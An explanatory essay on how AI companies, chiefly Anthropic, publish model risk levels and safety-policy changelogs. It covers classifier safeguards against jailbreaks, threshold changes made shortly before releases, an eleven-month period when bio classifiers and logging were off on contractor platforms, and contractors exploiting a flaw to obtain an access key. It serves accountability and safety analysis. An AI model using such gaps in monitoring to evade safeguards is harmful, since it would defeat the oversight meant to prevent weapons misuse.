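# Published risk levels for AI models and changelogs for AI safety policies: what they reveal and what outsiders can check

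## What companies publish about risk levels and policy changes, and why

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models publish a risk level for each major model and a dated list of changes to the policy that defines those levels. A risk level is the company's own classification of a model against written descriptions of dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. OpenAI uses words for its levels ("High", "Critical"), while Anthropic uses numbers ("ASL-3", where ASL stands for AI Safety Level). The policy, called a safety framework, lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the steps it commits to take if a model has them. Twelve companies have such a framework, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models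 for dangerous capabilities.

The central part of a framework is its capability thresholds, written descriptions of abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. Safeguards are filters that block harmful answers, limits on who may use the model, and security for its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could run without the filters. A company reports its tests and the resulting risk level in a system card, a document it publishes with the model. Since 2026 Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, periodic assessments of the risk from all its models, with some passages redacted.

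A changelog is a dated list of changes to a policy. Some companies also publish a redline, a copy of the policy that marks every change from the previous version. Anthropic (2023) keeps a changelog on the web page for its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. By the end of May 2026, it listed eight versions, four of them with a redline. The page had no redline for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two whole-number revisions, so readers had to compare the old and new texts themselves to see exactly what had changed.

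### Why a level needs a changelog

Suppose a company's framework says that a model reaches Level 3 if it at least doubles the share of steps that untrained volunteers get right when planning a dangerous laboratory procedure. At Level 3, the company must filter answers on the subject, vet anyone who wants fuller access, and tighten security for the model's weights. In March, it tests a model. Volunteers working alone get 20% of the steps right, and volunteers using the model get 45%. The company publishes "Level 3" and turns on the safeguards. In June, it changes "doubles" to "triples" in the framework. In September, it tests a stronger successor. Volunteers using the new model get 55% of the steps right, and the company publishes "Level 2".

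The new model gives more dangerous help than the old one and has fewer protections, but a reader who follows only the published levels will think it is safer. The changelog alone shows that a word changed in June, but not whether any model was near the threshold. Readers need both, with their dates, to see that the March wording would have required the company to guard the September model. The June change is a relaxation because it permits what the earlier version forbade. It may still have been right (perhaps doubling a low score turned out to be no real help to anyone), but readers can judge that only if the company gives its reasons.

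Risk labels are also hard to compare across companies because they refer to different things. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High and Critical by what a model can do. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. Since October 2024, Anthropic's ASL-3 has referred to a set of safeguards, which the company applies when a model reaches certain thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two separate stages, in which the developer first assesses whether a model crosses a threshold, and then whether the safeguards work and the remaining risk is acceptable.

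Readers cannot learn how well a company guards a model from the label "High", or what a model can do from the label "ASL-3". A company may apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution, when it has not found that the model crossed the threshold but cannot rule it out. Readers cannot tell from the label alone whether a classification is precautionary or based on a firm finding.

### From the first frameworks to the Seoul commitments

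Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its first Preparedness Framework that December. Governments were also pushing for publication. The British government asked companies that year to publish their AI safety policies, and its supporting document, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, offered ideas about what those policies might contain.

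The request became an international promise in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East, Europe and elsewhere signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Those without a framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The signatories also agreed to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and to explain how they would keep risks below them. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as METR quotes the text.

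The promise to inform the public was weaker. Under the clause, which Belfield (2025) quotes in full in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, companies would be publicly transparent about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share any withheld information with trusted parties, including their home governments. The commitments were voluntary, so each company judged for itself when the exception applied. The signatories did not promise to publish a risk level for each model or to date their policy amendments. Companies adopted those practices individually and unevenly.

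### What people hope to gain from publication

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the Seoul commitments would make companies "provide transparency and accountability on their plans to develop safe AI" (The Star, *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit*, 2024). Different people hope for different things from that transparency and accountability.

The most obvious reason to publish risk levels is to warn people. If a model can help with a cyberattack, network defenders and the officials who must plan for such an attack would want to know. The clause in the Seoul commitments on sharing details with home governments directly serves this purpose.

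Another reason to publish is the hope of holding a company to its commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislators increasingly treat the frameworks as external accountability mechanisms and build them into reporting requirements. Employees can use them too, because a written rule gives them a definite standard for reporting a breach. In March 2026 Anthropic posted a revised internal reporting policy with more channels for complaints and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate the Responsible Scaling Policy.

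Researchers want to compare companies, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes that outsiders grade each company's framework from A to F. It provides 21 indicators to make the criteria concrete and suggests surveying external researchers as one way to keep the graders independent. The 2025 evaluation scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Both methods grade the policy, so neither would reveal whether a company had assigned the right risk level to a particular model.

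One of Anthropic's stated aims is to spread good practice. In October 2024 it wrote that it had wanted to offer an example others could draw on when writing their policies, and that it hoped sharing its experience, including its mistakes, would help establish best practices.

Finally, publication can make it harder for a company to retreat quietly from its commitments. Anthropic has said that it will log all further changes on its web page and in the policy document. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but says it would "publicly acknowledge that we are making an adjustment". A company that has made such a promise can still back down, but it has to do so in public, and the hope is that this will sometimes deter it.

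### Why disclosure may not produce accountability

That last hope depends on embarrassment, which Fox (2007) doubts is reliable. In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, he argues that transparency works through shame, and that the shameless may not mind being exposed. He thinks it is more useful to ask which kinds of transparency lead to which kinds of accountability, and under what conditions.

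The most thorough attempt to find out is *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), which examines eighteen policies of "targeted transparency", in which a government requires organisations to disclose specific facts for a specific purpose, such as reducing injuries or pollution. Fung, Graham and Weil describe a cycle in which an organisation discloses something, users notice it, understand it and change what they do, and the organisation sees the change and alters its own behaviour in response. The cycle can break at any step. Even if every step happens, the policy can fail to achieve its purpose, so they distinguish a policy's effects from its effectiveness. For example, if nutrition labels lead shoppers to choose biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have had an effect without reducing heart disease.

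On their account, information changes decisions only if people find it valuable, can understand it, and have it when and where they make their choice. They also need alternatives, so a restaurant grade is little use in a town with one restaurant. AI risk levels face a difficulty that most of the book's cases do not. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects himself, but a customer who avoids a model rated High in biology protects hardly anyone, because the danger lies in what some other user might do with it. Pressure on the company therefore has to come mainly from governments, staff, journalists and researchers. Something similar happened with chemical safety sheets in American workplaces. Workers could understand only about 60% of the sheets' contents, and every documented case of training and disclosure improving their behaviour came from a unionised firm, where the union may have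 helped to interpret the sheets.

Two of the book's other cases are relevant to risk levels and changelogs. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government introduced a colour-coded ranking of the terrorist threat. When officials raised the level, millions of people did not know what they should do differently, and many came to ignore it. A more successful scheme required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and observers credited it with cutting those releases by nearly half in little more than a decade. Yet companies could estimate their releases in several ways and switch between them without notice, so some of the reported fall may have come from changes in method rather than lower releases. A changelog partly addresses this problem because it records when the method of classification changed.

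Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. Those that improved had well-organised users, benefited some of the disclosers, and provided content people could understand.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The favourite success story in this literature is about restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results in the window as an A, B or C, and the first cards went up in January 1998. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie combined records of every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 with quarterly revenue from sales-tax data and hospital admissions across California.

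The two economists found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Hygiene scores had not affected a restaurant's revenue before the cards, but afterwards a restaurant with an A took in about 5% more than it would have with a B. Inspectors might simply have become more lenient, so the economists also used the hospital records. Admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, which they took as evidence that kitchens had become cleaner.

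The estimate depends on a comparison of comparisons. Write F for the average (in logarithms) of food-borne admissions, D for the same average of other digestive admissions, and Δ for the change from before grading to after it. The effect of grading is then

(ΔF in Los Angeles − ΔF in the rest of California) − (ΔD in Los Angeles − ΔD in the rest of California).

This works only if food-borne illness in Los Angeles would otherwise have followed the same path as in the rest of the state, after adjusting for general trends in digestive illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) showed in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that it would not have. While designing a randomised trial of grading in Seattle, they found that food-borne admissions vary so much that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect there, so they studied Los Angeles again, using hospital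 data for 1983 to 2009. They reproduced the original result for the original years. The longer series showed that Southern California had a severe salmonella outbreak in the years before grading, and that admissions in Los Angeles were already falling from a 1994 peak when grading began.

They then ran the same analysis on other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect. They also found that the original regression forced food-borne and other digestive admissions outside Los Angeles to follow a single trend. When they corrected this flaw and used the rest of Southern California for comparison, the effect of grading disappeared.

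Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title. They maintained that illness had declined relative to California as a whole, but conceded that the decline was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. This is possible, since illness in the region fell most sharply around 1998, but it cannot explain a fall that began four years before the first grade cards were posted. The counties that shared the outbreak are also the more natural comparison, so the 20% figure should not carry much weight.

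This matters for the theory because, as Ho and colleagues point out, *Full Disclosure* took Los Angeles as its model of successful disclosure. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand. The Transparency Policy Project, the research group behind the book, reports that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start of the programme to 83% by 2003. But without the hospital result, it is much harder to tell whether kitchens became cleaner or inspectors became more generous. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found flaws in how authorities had designed and run such schemes.

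The inspectors who assigned those grades worked for the county and earned nothing from an A, whereas AI companies assign their own levels. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A company may be tempted to choose a lower level to avoid the cost and delay of stronger safeguards, although a higher level also advertises a powerful model. There is also no equivalent of the hospital records for checking the levels, because the harms in question are rare, and too catastrophic to let enough cases accumulate for a test.

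### Four questions to ask of a published level

Outsiders need to see the date of a risk level as well as the level itself, because the date shows which version of the framework the level refers to. Without the date, a reader of the imaginary company's September announcement could not tell which definition of Level 2 applied.

*Can outsiders see the reasons for assigning a level and for changing what a level means?* Fung and colleagues do not count a rating system as transparency if it gives no access to the underlying facts.

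Outsiders who want to check the evidence often depend on the company to report its own failings. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, but outsiders had little means of testing that judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best third-party assessments of AI companies lack features standard in established industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

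A voluntary safety framework carries no penalty of its own for false statements, which leaves mainly embarrassment, a consequence Fox thought unreliable. In the United States, by contrast, regulators can treat a food product with an inaccurate nutrition label as misbranded and take it off the market. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments when companies signed them, but said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Some legislatures have since begun to pass such measures.

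## Anthropic's safety levels for its models

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the day, including Anthropic's own. These showed early signs of dangerous abilities, such as that they might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but the instructions were too unreliable to use or no better than what a search engine would find. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 mostly undefined and promised to work out the tests for that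 level before training an ASL-3 model, but it dropped this commitment in March 2025.

Under this scheme, "ASL-3" could describe either a model or a set of safeguards, and the number meant much the same thing in both uses. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using "ASL" for models and kept it only for safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company wanted to match safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad classes of model.

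The new scheme split ASL-3 into a Deployment Standard, which guards against misuse by the model's users, and a Security Standard, which guards against theft of its weights. A threshold could require either or both. The change also let Anthropic put a model under ASL-3 without claiming that the model was dangerous, and Anthropic did so the first time it used the level.

### The first ASL-3 model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and activated both ASL-3 standards for it. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one test, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for those who could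 also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed and 42% for those who used Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day. Each group's margin of error was more than ten percentage points.

Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, as it had for every earlier model, and that it would apply the stronger safeguards while it studied the question further. This precaution let Anthropic release Opus 4 without first determining whether it had crossed the threshold, which is a hard scientific question. Anthropic could still rule this out for Sonnet 4, so that model stayed at ASL-2.

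The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that check the conversation for dangerous content. In the design Anthropic described in October 2024, a classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop a harmful answer partway through. Afterwards, a model that is cheap to run skims the conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model for detailed analysis. If these checks find a new jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards), staff retrain the classifiers to catch it.

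Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. Its May 2025 report on the deployment safeguards listed real-time classifiers to block harmful uses and more powerful offline classifiers to spot attempted jailbreaks. It also disclosed that some users could reach models whose output the classifiers did not restrict. The policy had allowed this since October 2024 for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, but required a combination of access controls and monitoring in place of the safeguards for the general public.

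Anthropic described its security measures as monitoring, audits and controls on access to the model weights. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed the security standard, which no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic announced a level for each major model in much the same way until early 2026, and then changed what it announced.

| Model | Release | What Anthropic announced |
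| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | ASL-3, as a precaution |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | CB-1 threshold probably crossed |
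| Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Treated as CB-1, judged not to be CB-2 |

### Why the 2026 policy stopped listing controls

Version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite from February 2026, kept the ASL labels only to describe existing safeguards. Anthropic explains in Appendix B that a specific list of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make and the kinds of attacker that argument must cover.

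For example, if a model could help amateurs with known weapons, the policy recommends that its developer make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing its weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy says this will probably require restrictions that are hard to jailbreak and precautions against opportunistic theft, but it does not prescribe them in detail. These recommendations are for the whole industry. Anthropic itself commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections.

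There is a good case for the change, because methods of attack and defence change faster than a policy does, and a company can meet every item on an old list while leaving a new vulnerability open. But people can disagree about whether an argument is strong, whereas with a list an employee or auditor can at least ask whether a particular control is running. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

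### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic replaced the single level with separate findings on known and novel weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities (CB stands for chemical and biological) if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use them. This is close to the threshold that Anthropic could not rule out Opus 4 having reached, but it excludes radiological and nuclear weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons and help given to well-funded professionals.

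Mythos Preview probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, according to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card. Two months later, Anthropic treated the model's successor, Mythos 5, as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could make well-resourced threat actors significantly more capable.

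This is more informative than "ASL-3" was. A biosecurity official can learn from it that Anthropic thinks both amateurs and professionals could get serious help from the model without safeguards, and that the company was unsure which side of the CB-2 line the model fell on. In its announcements, Anthropic gave Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 the same label, although it released them six months apart.

### Two weeks before Mythos 5

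Anthropic changed the CB-2 line on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy. It released Mythos 5 two weeks later, on 9 June, according to a notice from the company that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic means that a well-resourced team could use the model to carry out the whole process of designing and deploying a weapon, when it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates, there might be a few hundred such specialists in the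 world, and the weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a company cannot justify a new model by arguing that last year's was nearly as helpful.

Suppose a model halves the time such a team needs for every stage of the work except one, for which it still has to find a specialist. The old wording would seem to cover this model, because it has significantly helped the team. The new wording does not, because the model has not substituted for the specialist.

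The old definition is close to what Anthropic said about Mythos 5. "Significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" is hard to tell apart from "significantly help" threat actors. Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold unless another part of the definition, such as the severity of the weapon, excluded it. The new wording is therefore a relaxation, at least for models that give experts a great deal of help without replacing them. A model that crosses CB-2 calls for protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, and Anthropic also promises to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats.

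Anthropic publicly explained the change in a single clause, writing that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". This explanation has some merit. If a shortage of world-class experts has kept such weapons from being made, a model that replaces those experts matters far more than one that speeds up their assistants.

Anthropic changed the test shortly before it announced a close result on it, but the dates do not show why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, must propose any change, and the board must approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. Drafting therefore probably began well before 26 May, and the new wording may have come out of ordinary work on how people would build such weapons. But testing a model also takes time, and the people who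 approved the wording may have seen early results for Mythos 5. To distinguish between these explanations, an outsider would need the dates of the first draft and the first relevant results. A company in this position can remove much of the suspicion by publishing its finding under both the old and new wording.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, discusses the change and accepts the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering no others. He complains more broadly that when a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he now expects the company to change the threshold or find some other way around it. He also expects a company to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold even when it technically had not. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI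 have mostly made good release decisions so far. He would still set a much higher bar for loosening a rule while a release is pending, because people in a hurry to ship a product will always find reasons why the rule should not apply. That seems right whatever happened in May, since a threshold is supposed to bind the company when following it is inconvenient.

### Finding the level of a product

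In 2025, readers could find a Claude model's safety level in its announcement, but by the summer of 2026 they had to work it out from several pieces of information.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are one model in two configurations. The CB-1 finding describes what the underlying model can do, while the safeguards depend on the product. For example, when Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cyberattacks, they route it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs roughly as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

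The safeguards can also change while the finding stays the same. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, so that it blocked far fewer harmless requests than at launch. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and those about dual-use research, meaning legitimate work that could also help someone make a weapon. Someone who knew only that Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 would not know about this change.

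Anthropic still uses the ASL label, but has moved it to the back of a long document. According to the table of contents of its first Risk Report, from February 2026, the list of Claude models and the explanation of the ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels are both on page 99. The second report, from August, is 186 pages long.

Until 25 June, the executive summary of the Mythos 5 system card described the risk from misalignment (the model itself pursuing harmful ends) as "low", while section 2.4 called it "very low", so even a diligent reader could have got the rating wrong. Anthropic corrected the summary and logged the correction with its date (Anthropic, 2026). In August it raised its company-wide rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Ordinary customers can no longer be expected to keep track of these ratings, though specialists can.

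### Eleven months without the filters

The August report also contained a correction about the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic first deployed models with the blocking biological classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. Contractors use these platforms to talk to the models and rate their answers for use in training. According to The Next Web's account of the report, about 50,000 people had such access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

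The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic never reached any of the systems for reviewing conversations. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic wrote that many vendors lacked screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". Anthropic thought such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026.

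Close readers of Anthropic's 2025 documents knew that some users had access without the classifiers, but they also had reason to believe, from the same documents, that Anthropic had compensated for this. In October 2024 Anthropic had planned to examine how trustworthy each such partner was and whether the intended use was beneficial, and its policy required access controls and monitoring wherever the usual safeguards did not apply. On the feedback platforms, however, the vetting was often too weak and the monitoring was missing. During those eleven months Anthropic announced ASL-3 for five models, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6.

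To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to flag harmful biological content in every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same systems. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

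Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The evidence is somewhat reassuring, but staff read only 92 of a vast number of transcripts, and the conclusion about the rest depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right ones. An attacker who spread questions over many innocent-looking conversations would be the hardest to catch this way. According to The Next Web, finding this gap made Anthropic think it more likely that there were others it did not know about.

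Anthropic published its first Risk Report while the gap was still open and had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August it therefore revised its published rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies the affected category as non-novel chemical and biological weapons and describes the change as quiet. Axios and most other outlets led with the misalignment rating instead.

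The Next Web does not report who noticed the gap. Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 about a different failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models for things outside their assigned work. Mythos Preview was exposed this way for about two weeks, also without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and found no theft of weights or customer data.

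Ordinary customers could not have discovered the classifier gap, because the filters worked normally on the public products. One of the contractors might have noticed a model answering a question it should have refused. But Anthropic had said publicly that it exempted some users, so the contractor could not have known that the answer was a mistake. Only people inside the company could have seen that logs were missing.

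Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to describe noteworthy cases in which the company's safeguards differed from those described in the previous report. Anthropic said it also wanted to prompt other developers to look for similar gaps. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He says his praise assumes that the company has not silently left out the worst ones.

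External review might not have caught the problem sooner. Under the policy, outside reviewers receive a version of the Risk Report with few or no redactions and may ask follow-up questions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request such a review but did not for the August report. A reviewer in February would have read a report that did not consider the feedback platforms. A good reviewer might have asked about contractors, but would have needed access to the systems themselves to find the flag.

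## Anthropic's policy amendments of 2024 and 2025

The exemption for trusted users was one of the changes Anthropic made in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024. Anthropic followed it with two shorter amendments, version 2.1 on 31 March 2025 and version 2.2 on 14 May 2025. Anthropic gives reasons for all three versions in the changelog, so readers can check each reason against the old and new rules.

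Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented version 2.0 as "more flexible and nuanced", though the new version was also stricter in one respect. Under the 2023 policy, a warning from a test triggered stronger safeguards. From October 2024, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. It later treated Opus 4 this way because it could not show this. Version 2.0 also relaxed several other rules, including the schedule for testing.

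### Testing less often, without the buffer

The 2023 testing schedule depended on "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. A model with four times the effective compute of another performs as if its developer had used four times the computing power with the same techniques. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It set the warning threshold low, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute between that threshold and the level at which a model would be dangerous. A model just under the threshold at one test should therefore still have been below the dangerous level at the next, after a fourfold increase.

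Version 2.0 kept the fourfold trigger, lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, and replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further training would change the results. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. It also wrote that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the buffer's size with confidence.

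Each reason is plausible when read alone, and the changelog lists the two changes under separate headings. Their combined effect is easier to see with some arithmetic. In a footnote to version 2.1, Anthropic gave an informal estimate that improvements made after training are worth a threefold increase in compute per year. Suppose a model just avoids the alarm, then grows almost fourfold through further training before the next test. Its total growth between tests could be

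- 4 × 3^(1/4) ≈ 5.3 on the three-month schedule
- 4 × 3^(1/2) ≈ 6.9 on the six-month schedule.

Only the old schedule fits inside a sixfold buffer. The estimate is rough, and the exact figures matter less than the fact that Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests while giving up the margin meant to cover it. Anthropic was honest to admit that a buffer nobody can measure offers little protection. Still, not knowing how close a model is to being dangerous is normally a reason to test it more often. Anthropic's best reply is that a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability altogether, and running such a test twice as often doesn't help.

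### From a threshold to a checkpoint

The 2023 policy also put a model at ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks in an appendix. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic then tests the model further and aims to have the ASL-3 security measures fully or nearly in place, but the higher standard does not apply automatically.

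Anthropic wrote that the original threshold was a stopgap while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed these abilities required ASL-3 at the levels it had first considered. This explanation includes the company's conclusion but not what it had learned in the intervening year.

One early critic of version 2.0 complained that Anthropic had replaced measurable triggers with the judgement of executives who have strong commercial reasons to release a model. Another reader replied that the 2023 policy hadn't fully specified its tests either, and that the executives could only approve or reject a case that staff had already made. The critic conceded this but maintained that the 2023 policy's "half the tasks" trigger was more objective than any in version 2.0.

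Under the old policy, if a model met the trigger, Anthropic could decide that the test had been too cautious and write a new one. But it had to pause training while it did so and update the public policy before resuming, so outsiders would have seen the override. Under version 2.0, Anthropic records the equivalent judgement in an internal Capability Report and publishes a summary when it deploys the model. Anthropic says it no longer fixes tests in advance because its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one. That is a fair reason to drop board approval, but Anthropic could have kept the public notice without it.

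### Distillation attacks

In Version 2.0, the ASL-2 security standard no longer included a commitment to protect against distillation attacks, in which someone trains their own model on a large number of another model's answers. The new model can reproduce many of the original's abilities without anyone stealing its weights. Anthropic reasoned that distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but that ASL-2 models had not reached potentially harmful thresholds.

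The first half of that sentence implies that the protection belongs at ASL-3, but the ASL-3 standards in versions 2.1 and 2.2 do not mention distillation. The security standard covers attempts to steal model weights, and someone can distill a model without them. Anthropic might cover the threat under its general duty to map out how an adversary could misuse a model, but it did not replace the commitment it removed with another specific one.

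### The shortfalls Anthropic reported

Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy, which listed four shortfalls. Two were the late evaluations and the tests that lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy, though one reading of the text required an amendment. In one domain, it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead of designing its tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

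The delay was trivial, and Anthropic used the extra days to improve the tests. The missing buffer was more serious, because it was a central safety margin in the 2023 policy and, for at least one kind of danger, had only ever been an aim. Anthropic judged the risk minimal while models' abilities were improving smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

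Version 2.0 loosened the rules that Anthropic had missed in three of the four shortfalls. It doubled the testing interval, stopped requiring tests fixed in advance, and dropped the buffer. Anthropic concluded from the review that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its own compliance better. A first attempt at a policy like this was bound to contain unworkable rules, and trying to follow them for a year is a good way to find out which they are. But if a company may rewrite any rule it fails to meet, its failures have no consequences. The three-day delay, for example, is evidence that the deadline was tight, but not that it should have been twice as long.

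### A promise that disappeared before the changelog recorded it

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, the tests for ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on, so that its policy would always cover the models it trained.

According to the changelog, this promise ended on 31 March 2025 with version 2.1. Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels and grouping them that way would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

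The policy texts suggest that Anthropic dropped the promise earlier, in version 2.0 of October 2024. The chapters on thresholds, testing and deployment in that version no longer contain it. Instead, Anthropic wrote that it was "currently working on defining" the thresholds for ASL-4, and that it would assess a model against these "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying it under ASL-3. This moved the deadline from before training to before release, which matters because a thief or a rogue employee can misuse a model that has been trained but not released. The changelog entry for version 2.0 has eleven headings, and none of them covers this change. The changelog first mentioned it five and a half months later, in wording that implies the original promise had been in force until then.

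Anthropic may have considered the October wording a new form of the same promise, in which case it would have had nothing to record until it abandoned the idea. Even so, the entry for version 2.0 should have mentioned the later deadline. Anthropic's policy page was even less informative. Its summary of version 2.1 describes "minor updates" and mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds, but not the old commitment it replaced. Without redlines for versions 2.0 and 2.1, a reader could find the discrepancy only by comparing three long documents.

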